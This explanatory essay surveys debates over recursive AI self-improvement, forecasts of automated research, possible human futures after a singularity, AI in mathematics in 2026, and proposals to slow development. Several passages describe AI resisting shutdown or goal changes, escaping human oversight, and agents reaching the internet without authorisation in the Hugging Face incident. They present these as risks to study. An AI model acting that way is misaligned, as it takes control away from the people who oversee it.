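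METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This counts against *Lossy self-improvement*, a sceptical essay that expects self-improvement to be "lossy" rather than recursive. The essay accepts that AI will become central to AI development. But it relies on Allen's complexity brake to argue that as a company puts more computing power and agents into a problem, it loses more of their work to repetition and friction, so progress will look closer to linear in hindsight. Friction could still slow progress later, since METR's view covers only one year and Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks.

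### Naam's estimate that the loop is too weak

The most prominent recent argument against an explosion is Naam (2026), *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, which appeared the day before the Cambridge paper. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, and he expects very rapid progress. But he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and stronger still to cause an explosion.

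He compares how much AI adds to research with how quickly research gets harder. He argues that large increases in inputs, such as code, bring sharply diminishing returns in actual progress. Companies also need exponentially more resources to keep up the same pace, so part of AI's contribution may only prevent a slowdown. He cites OpenAI's internal data as further evidence that the loop is weak. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much AI's work contributes to finished improvements and how fast research gets harder, neither of which has been measured well.

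In Yudkowsky's terms, a loop that only just sustains itself has a *k* of 1. Naam's estimate would put *k* between 0.1 and 0.2, so each improvement leads to another a tenth to a fifth as large. A chain like that adds 11 to 25 percent to what people achieve by themselves. METR's estimate of AI's contribution suggests a *k* of about 0.4. The comparison is crude, because METR measured the benefit of all the AI Anthropic had, whereas *k* depends on what one further improvement adds. But even 0.4 is far below 1, so METR's result does not contradict Naam's claim that the loop can't yet sustain itself.

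METR's assessment weakens one of Naam's premises. He wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration, and the assessment came out in November, using models that the public had not seen. A doubling of speed is not a runaway process, but it makes the loop's current strength a poor guide to its strength in a year or two. If AI's share of the work can go from 1 percent to 26 percent in five months, a gap of a factor of five or ten might close quickly. However, the last tasks to be automated may be the ones where judgement matters most, and models still do badly on tests of judgement.

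The estimate also treats the loop as one system. A company whose loop is too weak could still benefit from improvements its rivals discover, so the industry as a whole might cross the threshold before any single company does.

Naam presents his figure as provisional. He notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, that he could be the next to do so, and that everyone needs better data. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, calls himself agnostic about whether an explosion will happen and thinks AI in 2040 will look "godlike" either way. In a later essay, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Smith doubts that discussions of AI safety should centre on the question.

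### Has any AI improved itself without people?

In December 2025 it was still reasonable to claim that no AI system had shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement. Whether that claim held through 2026 depends partly on how its terms are defined. In a note published by METR (2026), two economists who study the subject complain that very different definitions of recursive self-improvement have caused a lot of confusion.

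AI agents can now improve parts of themselves. The blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of a model's harness, the software around it that manages its tools and handles errors. People working on the coding agent Cline had raised one model's score on Terminal Bench, a test of command-line work, from 47 to 57 percent by hand. A few months later, an agent spent 17 hours and about $50 applying the same method to the Chinese model Kimi K3. Kimi K3 then completed 79 of 89 tasks, up from 69, because of changes such as better retries and a way to notice when it was stuck in a loop.

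That was autonomous, but there is no evidence that the improved system was any better at finding the next change. Liu and colleagues draw this distinction between an agent and its improver. The results also depend heavily on the circumstances. The HarnessOpt-Bench benchmark has agents edit their harness, then tests the new version on hidden tasks. The gains varied sharply across 111 runs with five models and four kinds of task.

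The loop inside Anthropic has lasted longer and affects the models themselves, but people still directed most of the research there in August. Agents have improved themselves autonomously for a matter of hours, while the loops that companies have sustained for many months have included people. The claim of December 2025 therefore still holds if one system has to meet both conditions.

### When forecasters expect full automation and superintelligence

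Several people close to the subject have given dates. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?* quotes an essay in which Clark describes his own expectations. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defends his forecast in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026).

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
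|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Todd | Claude leads research inside Anthropic | Mid-2027 |
| Benjamin Todd | AI research is close to fully automated | Plausibly by the end of 2027 |
| Chan and colleagues, citing tentative extrapolations | AI can carry out research projects that last months | Mid-2028 |
| Jack Clark | AI could build its own successor with no human involvement | More than 60 percent likely by the end of 2028 |
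| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |

Most of these forecasts extend the same few trends, so they are not independent. Clark also co-founded one of the companies trying to automate research, which gives him better information than most people and a stronger reason to believe the attempt will succeed. Patel's forecast is notable because he has long argued that current models lack basic abilities to learn on the job, and that this limits their usefulness.

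Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how much AI would speed up research. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from its report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy.

Only Patel's date is for superintelligence. The others are for the automation of research, and an explosion would still require the loop to keep strengthening after that. Davidson wrote in response to METR's report that it made him much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow.

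## Could human affairs continue past a singularity?

Even if automated research did set off an explosion, that wouldn't settle what became of people. Ulam wrote that human affairs "as we know them" could not continue, which could describe at least four futures:

- Humans die out.
- Humans survive, but machines, or a few people who command them, make the decisions that matter.
- Humans turn into something else, by merging with machines or moving into them.
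- People live on as people, but familiar institutions such as paid work, schools or nation states do not.

On the last reading, human affairs have already ended at least twice, since almost nobody lives as people did before farming and few live as people did before industry. A third change of that kind could be the largest in history, but people would survive it.

The outcome would depend most on whether people could control advanced AI, because otherwise their future would depend on whatever goals the machines had. Even if people had control, it would matter whether human work kept its value, since people whom others need can bargain for a share of what they make. People with control and comfortable incomes could still blunder into disaster if change came faster than their governments, courts and schools could adapt.

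### Von Neumann's own answer

Two years before he died, von Neumann (1955) argued in *Can we survive technology?*, an essay for *Fortune* magazine, that technology had outgrown the planet. Since the eighteenth century, industry and states had absorbed the tensions of progress by spreading over more territory, but by 1955 there was no room left to spread into. Nuclear weapons could already strike anywhere, and he expected people to control the climate within a few decades.

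He also noticed that people had used faster machines to run larger operations in the same time, because human reaction times and habits limited how quickly most things could happen.

Von Neumann expected the crisis to grow far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980, and thought nobody could say how it would end. He expected that people would need new political forms, and that most first guesses about them would be wrong. But he ended hopefully, writing that the species had faced similar tests before and seemed to have "a congenital ability to come through, after varying amounts of trouble". He thought nobody could provide a complete recipe in advance, and named only the qualities required, which were patience, flexibility and intelligence.

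If von Neumann was thinking along the lines of his essay "Can We Survive Technology?" when he talked to Ulam, he probably meant that old institutions would end and people would adapt. This is a guess, because the essay is about bombs, energy and weather, not machines cleverer than people.

His detailed forecasts were mixed. He wrote that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, ten years before most politicians heard of the problem. But he also thought that energy might be free within a few decades.

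Von Neumann's hopeful ending is harder to apply to a singularity than to the atomic age. As he observed, humans set the pace in every test they have come through. An intelligence explosion would remove that limit, at least for work that machines can do without people. His confidence in human adaptability may still be justified, but the record he based it on doesn't include a case like this.

### Extinction and loss of control

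Good's argument had assumed a docile machine. Vinge thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence, because an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He listed human extinction as one possibility and repeated Drexler's remark that governments with such technology might decide they no longer needed citizens.

But Vinge thought extinction might not be the most frightening outcome. Just as people keep animals for many purposes, superhuman minds might find uses for minds of about human ability. Some of these might do nothing but process signals inside a larger machine. Others might be quite like us, but so single-minded that today they would be put in a mental hospital. None would need to be flesh and blood, yet they might be the closest thing to humans left.

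The best argument for expecting disaster is that machines could endanger people without being hostile to them. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and materials, and people use a lot of both. People might also try to switch a machine off or change its goal, and stopping them would help the machine achieve its current goal. If it could plan much better than they could, it would probably manage to stop them. So a machine whose goal was only slightly wrong might be as dangerous as a hostile one, and engineers can't yet reliably check what goals their training has produced.

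An intelligence explosion would make such mistakes harder to catch. Chan and colleagues warn that people may have little or no oversight of automated AI research, so that superintelligent systems could irreversibly escape human control. A flaw in one system could pass to several generations of successors before a human researcher had studied the original. At the extreme, this could marginalise humanity or drive it extinct, as Stan reports from the same paper.

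The paper describes two more risks that could arise even if machines did as they were told. Society might not adapt in time to AI-designed diseases, attacks on power grids or sudden unemployment. A modest lead in AI could also become decisive, which would weaken the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on each other. The mere prospect of a decisive lead might start a war.

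In 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents reached the internet without authorisation in the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that one of the richest AI companies could not reliably contain its own systems. It doesn't show that the agents were seeking power, and OpenAI was still able to respond by pausing training of its most capable models.

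A gradual takeoff would help, because people could find and fix faults in weaker systems before building stronger ones. How much it would help is uncertain. A system too weak to overpower anyone has little to gain by trying, so its good behaviour is only limited evidence that a more powerful successor would also behave well.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control slowly, without any machine seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need humans. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to make it and pass it on.

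As AI becomes cheaper and better at these roles, each organisation has a good reason to use it, and those that refuse fall behind. No single replacement does much harm, but the less an institution needs people, the less it loses by ignoring them. The effects reinforce one another. For example, companies that earn money from automated work can spend it on changing the law, and AI that produces most of what people read and watch can make the change seem normal. By the time people object, they may no longer be able to apply pressure by striking, withholding taxes or refusing to serve in the army.

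Oil states give some idea of how this could work. A government that gets its income from oil instead of taxes can often get away with neglecting its citizens, and some do. Others, such as Norway, treat them very well, but Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil.

One reply is that many people already have influence without being economically necessary. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. This shows that votes and laws can protect people whose labour nobody needs. However, pensioners live in societies where other humans still run the police, the courts and the army. If machines ran these too, votes would protect people only if the machines, or whoever commanded them, respected the results.

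I find this argument harder to dismiss than the takeover scenarios, because the outcome it describes requires no sudden leap in ability and could come about even if machines did exactly what their owners asked. The argument is much weaker as a prediction of extinction, because institutions that no longer needed people might neglect them for a very long time without killing them, especially if the same machines had made food and housing almost free.

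### Becoming something else

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers asked what place people could have in a world with machines far more intelligent than they are. He found four options:

- *Extinction*: no humans remain.
- *Isolation*: humans live apart from the machines, with little or no contact.
- *Inferiority*: humans live among the machines as much lesser beings.
- *Integration*: humans become superintelligent themselves.

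He found the first three unattractive. Isolation would mean deliberately ignoring most of what was happening in the world, and inferiority would leave human achievements with little significance. That left integration, which in the long run would mean uploading, because a brain made of cells would probably be too slow to keep up, however many devices people attached to it.

Kurzweil reaches the same conclusion with more enthusiasm. He expects people to merge with their machines gradually, beginning with tiny devices in the brain. On this view, human affairs would continue because people themselves would become the superintelligent beings.

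That depends on whether an uploaded person is still the same person, and Chalmers gives an argument on each side. Suppose a scanner copies your brain into a computer and leaves the original unharmed. You are still in your body, so the mind in the computer seems to be someone else with your memories. Destroying your original brain would not turn the copy into you, so uploading that destroys the brain looks like death.

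Suppose that surgeons replace 1 percent of your brain each month with circuits that do the same job. You wake up after the first operation feeling and thinking as before, and it would be strange to say that you had died. The same is true of the second. After a hundred months you are entirely electronic, and there was no month in which you stopped existing. Chalmers was reasonably confident that he would survive gradual uploading, and less confident about quick uploading.

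Even Kurzweil has doubts about copying. In his 2001 essay, he imagined someone telling him that they had copied him overnight and no longer needed his old body, and he admitted that he might object. But he pointed out that the body constantly replaces its own material, so ordinary survival can't require keeping the same atoms.

Chalmers thought that an upload would be conscious, because it is hard to see at what point during gradual replacement of the brain a person's experience could fade or vanish while they went on behaving and talking exactly as before. If he is wrong, a world of uploads would contain only convincing imitations of people, and humanity would have gone extinct by integrating with machines.

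The argument from gradual replacement supports uploading much better than it supports enhancement. In gradual uploading, each new circuit does the same job as the cells it replaces, so the person at the end thinks like the person at the start. Enhancement is supposed to change how a person thinks, so a long series of small improvements could produce a being with little in common with the original, even if every step felt like ordinary growth.

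Vinge argued that a person could not live forever and remain the same person. A mind that never grew would, after a few thousand years, seem "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". If it kept growing, it would eventually be so much greater than the original that he wondered what fellow-feeling it could have for the person it had once been. He thought people who preferred to stay as they were might at best be treated kindly, perhaps even given "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves".

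A more practical difficulty is that superintelligence may arrive before people are able to merge with it. Nobody has copied a human mind, whereas AI already does a substantial part of AI research. If superintelligence comes first, people could merge with it only if it helped them to, or at least allowed it. They would then need to solve the problem of control before merging, and could not rely on merging to solve it.

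### The case that life goes on

Sam Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) makes the best-known argument for continuity. He wrote that the takeoff had started but would feel gradual to the people living through it. He observed that people are amazed when AI writes a good paragraph and soon wonder when it will write a good novel. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also expected the world to become rich so quickly that governments could consider policies they could never have afforded before. He argued that a farmer from a thousand years ago would think most of us had fake jobs, and that our descendants' jobs may look just as fake to us. He predicted that in the 2030s people would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes.

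Altman is probably right that people get used to almost anything, but getting used to a change doesn't make it safe. His forecast also depends on companies solving the problem of making AI do what people really want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country has too much of it. The pessimists doubt these things will happen. He and they could therefore agree about what would follow from success and disagree only about how likely it is. Altman also runs one of these companies, so he has an obvious interest in people seeing its product as gentle.

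In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a case for continuity that relies less on good intentions. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people remained in charge. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products, which is slower, and from adopting those products, which is slower still. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals.

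They expect people to keep control of AI much as they do of other powerful systems, with audits, access limits and automatic cut-offs. They think a growing share of human work will consist of directing and supervising AI. They doubt that superintelligence is a useful idea. Apart from games such as chess, they see few real tasks in which human limits are severe enough for AI to far outperform people.

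The argument about adoption is the stronger part. It explains why a technology can be impressive in a laboratory but have little visible effect on the economy. It explains less about progress inside AI companies.

Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, defended continuity more radically in 1998, in the discussion that Hanson organised. His only comment was that most of humanity wouldn't take part. He wrote that any singularity "can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". In an equation without friction, a child's swing pushed at the right moment every time rises higher without limit. Adding a friction term keeps the height finite. Benford thought that glitches, power failures and ordinary human resistance would limit runaway progress in the same way.

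If a small group did advance beyond everyone else's understanding, he expected that most people would hardly notice. The group still could not travel faster than light, and it would need the rest of humanity for physical supplies and protection. This is close to Chalmers's option of isolation, but from the perspective of those left behind.

Friction keeps the swing's height finite, but if the friction is light, the swing can still go very high. Benford's comment is therefore a good answer to people who expect infinite progress, but not to those who expect a great deal of it. He also predicted that the group would have to defend itself against "outraged humanity", yet people are unlikely to be outraged by something they have hardly noticed. Both predictions could be true at different times, but then people would start to notice when the group wanted something they had, such as land or electricity.

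### A century of change in ten years

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the world could be in serious trouble even if companies solve the problem of control and every AI does what its makers intend. They expect AI to produce about a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten, and ask the reader to imagine all the progress since 1925 happening that quickly.

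If the century after 1925 had been compressed into a decade, someone would have flown non-stop across the Pacific late in 1925 and walked on the Moon in 1929. Physicists would have discovered nuclear fission in the middle of 1926 and tested a bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real discussions, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would have chosen a different and much riskier course.

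Human thought, conversation and learning would not speed up along with technology, and neither would elections. If everything sped up by the same amount, history would run faster but end up in the same place. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest imagining that technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If technology advanced at ten times the usual pace, an American president would face forty years' worth of inventions in a four-year term, with laws and officials from before most of them existed.

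They list several decisions that would arrive in quick succession: how to prevent new weapons of mass destruction, who may claim resources in space, whether digital minds have rights, and how to stop whoever controls superintelligence from taking over. People normally learn to handle such decisions by trial and error over a lifetime or more, and some of these would be very hard to reverse.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that superintelligent AI advisers would help a lot, but some of the problems would come before anyone had advisers they could trust, and some solutions only work if people adopt them early. For example, countries might agree to share power while none of them knows which will end up ahead, but be much less willing once one of them is winning. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend acting before an intelligence explosion begins, by spreading data centres across several democracies,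 drafting law on digital minds and space, and developing AI tools for making decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor's work suggests another reply, that if institutions are slow to change, they will also be slow to adopt new technology, so inventions will spread no faster than the world can absorb them. This is partly true, and it may be the best reason to expect a milder decade than MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. But slow adoption doesn't delay everything equally, so a sudden burst of invention could bring some of its dangers well before most of its benefits. A new pathogen needs only one group willing to release it, whereas a new medicine has to pass through trials, regulators, hospitals and doctors before it does much good.

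### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the first field in which people can see what happens when machines overtake the experts within months. In mid-2025, AI matched the world's best school pupils at the International Mathematical Olympiad (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Students who had started a doctorate in autumn 2025 were then in their second year.

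djbinder writes that nothing like this had happened before in the history of science. The largest batch of results came on 6 October, when OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27 percent. The results covered 90 of the top 500 problems in an AI-made ranking of the whole subject. The average result took about three hours of the computing available to an ordinary subscriber on ChatGPT's most expensive plan. The paper's very rough estimate of the cost is $100 to $1,000 per result. Only about a fifth of the results were counterexamples, so most were of the harder kind, in which the model had to prove that something always holds.

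These results are hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI would far outperform people at only a few real tasks. They also didn't depend on institutions adapting first, since producing a proof doesn't require a factory, licence or customer.

In September, before most of this, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had protested in a declaration published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems in many fields, but objected that AI companies treat solving problems as the goal, while mathematicians treat it as a sign of understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem nearly always came with new ideas, which other people then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. Machines that produce answers faster than anyone can digest them could break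 this link between solving problems and understanding them.

The medallists also worried about students. Supervisors give students problems more to develop their skills than because anyone needs the answers. If a machine can supply every answer a beginner could hope to find, it is unclear how beginners will become experts. The declaration suggests that other professions will face the same difficulty, because in many of them years of training produce understanding as well as finished work.

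Some mathematicians blame their own profession as well as the companies. In *Slow Maths*, Gallagher (2026), who heads the French Mathematical Society, compares AI to doping in sport. People first used AI to check a bibliography, then to do a calculation, and then to find out which calculation to do. But Gallagher says the profession had already turned research into a race, with ever larger prizes for a few heroes and frantic competition to publish.

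*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) gives an example of what was wrong with the race to prove theorems first. David Bessis had already left research when he announced what he considers his best theorem, in a remark on the last slide of a talk. He never wrote out the proof, and he later realised that by claiming the result he had removed anyone else's reason to write it up. The system rewarded whoever was first, even though an explanation would have been more useful to everyone. AI ruins that system, but people still need explanations.

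Several roles are still open to people. Someone has to decide which problems matter (OpenAI's model was given its list), confirm that the formal statement a computer has checked is the one mathematicians were asking about, and turn hundreds of proofs into ideas others can use. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for the October results, but has no doubt that people who understood the new ideas in all 372 papers could do many new things with them, some of practical value. He adds that people could also leave the understanding and the applications to AI.

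The October proofs also drew on human work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant branch of mathematics. He was stunned that OpenAI's model used the trick, and two papers based on it, to solve two unrelated problems. Machines may not always need people to supply such tricks, since they now have a very large stock to combine and can add to it themselves.

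Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well". In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that standards of understanding have changed before. The proof of one theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, is already too long for any one person to absorb fully. A whole community may have to interpret what AI produces, as it does with the longest human proofs.

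None of mathematicians' remaining roles is safe just because machines can't fill it yet. Models may soon choose problems and explain proofs better than people do. The role most likely to last is understanding mathematics for its own sake, because a machine can't do that on a person's behalf. As djbinder notes, Go players kept competing after machines surpassed them. But a theorem that a machine has proved stays proved, so mathematicians can't go on proving theorems in the same way. They can still learn and teach. Whether anyone will pay them to do so probably depends on how much universities and governments value people who understand things that machines understand better.

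Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work as the singularity approached, until "true technological unemployment" arrived. Workers in most occupations may get less warning of it than mathematicians had. Most jobs combine tasks that AI does well with tasks it does badly, and an employer can't replace the worker until AI can handle nearly all of them. Employment could therefore stay high while AI takes over one task after another, then fall quickly once few are left. Mathematicians have mostly kept their jobs because universities pay them to teach as well as to prove theorems.

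### Can anyone slow it down?

Vinge thought it was hopeless to try to give institutions more time to adapt. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he wrote, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

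Von Neumann had argued much the same about technology in general, concluding that "for progress there is no cure." Useful and harmful techniques, he wrote, are so closely related that nobody can ban one without the other, and attempts to keep military science secret succeed for perhaps five years. A ban would have to apply everywhere, and he thought any authority strong enough to enforce it would already have solved the world's political problems.

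Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

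Anthropic chose to lose some time in a close race, although competition was expected to prevent such delays. OpenAI had also paused training after its agents escaped. But Anthropic's rivals could keep working, so its delay probably slowed the field by much less than six weeks.

This supports Vinge's view of what a single company can achieve, but it doesn't test his claim about governments acting together. The people most worried about an intelligence explosion disagree over how far governments should go. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern AI. He proposes legal limits, including what Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. But Amodei considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable,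 partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

Writing for the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how AI might develop, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that Amodei's essay is a step in the right direction but doesn't go far enough. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so the slowdown would have to be international. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China proved determined to race regardless, Lifland would have American companies resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

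Vinge and von Neumann may have been too pessimistic about agreements. Fewer than a dozen countries have nuclear weapons today, though many people in the 1950s expected them to spread widely. One reason is that enriching uranium takes large plants that inspectors and satellites can find. The most advanced AI also needs large, conspicuous facilities, and only a few companies can make the best chips. Chan and colleagues recommend developing ways now to check compliance, so that governments could sign an agreement to slow AI development without having to trust one another.

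Advances in software would make such an agreement harder to maintain than a nuclear one. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year. If governments limited the number of chips used for training, after two years the same chips could do the work of about nine times as many. Governments would therefore have to keep lowering the limit or restrict software research too, which inspectors can't detect by satellite.
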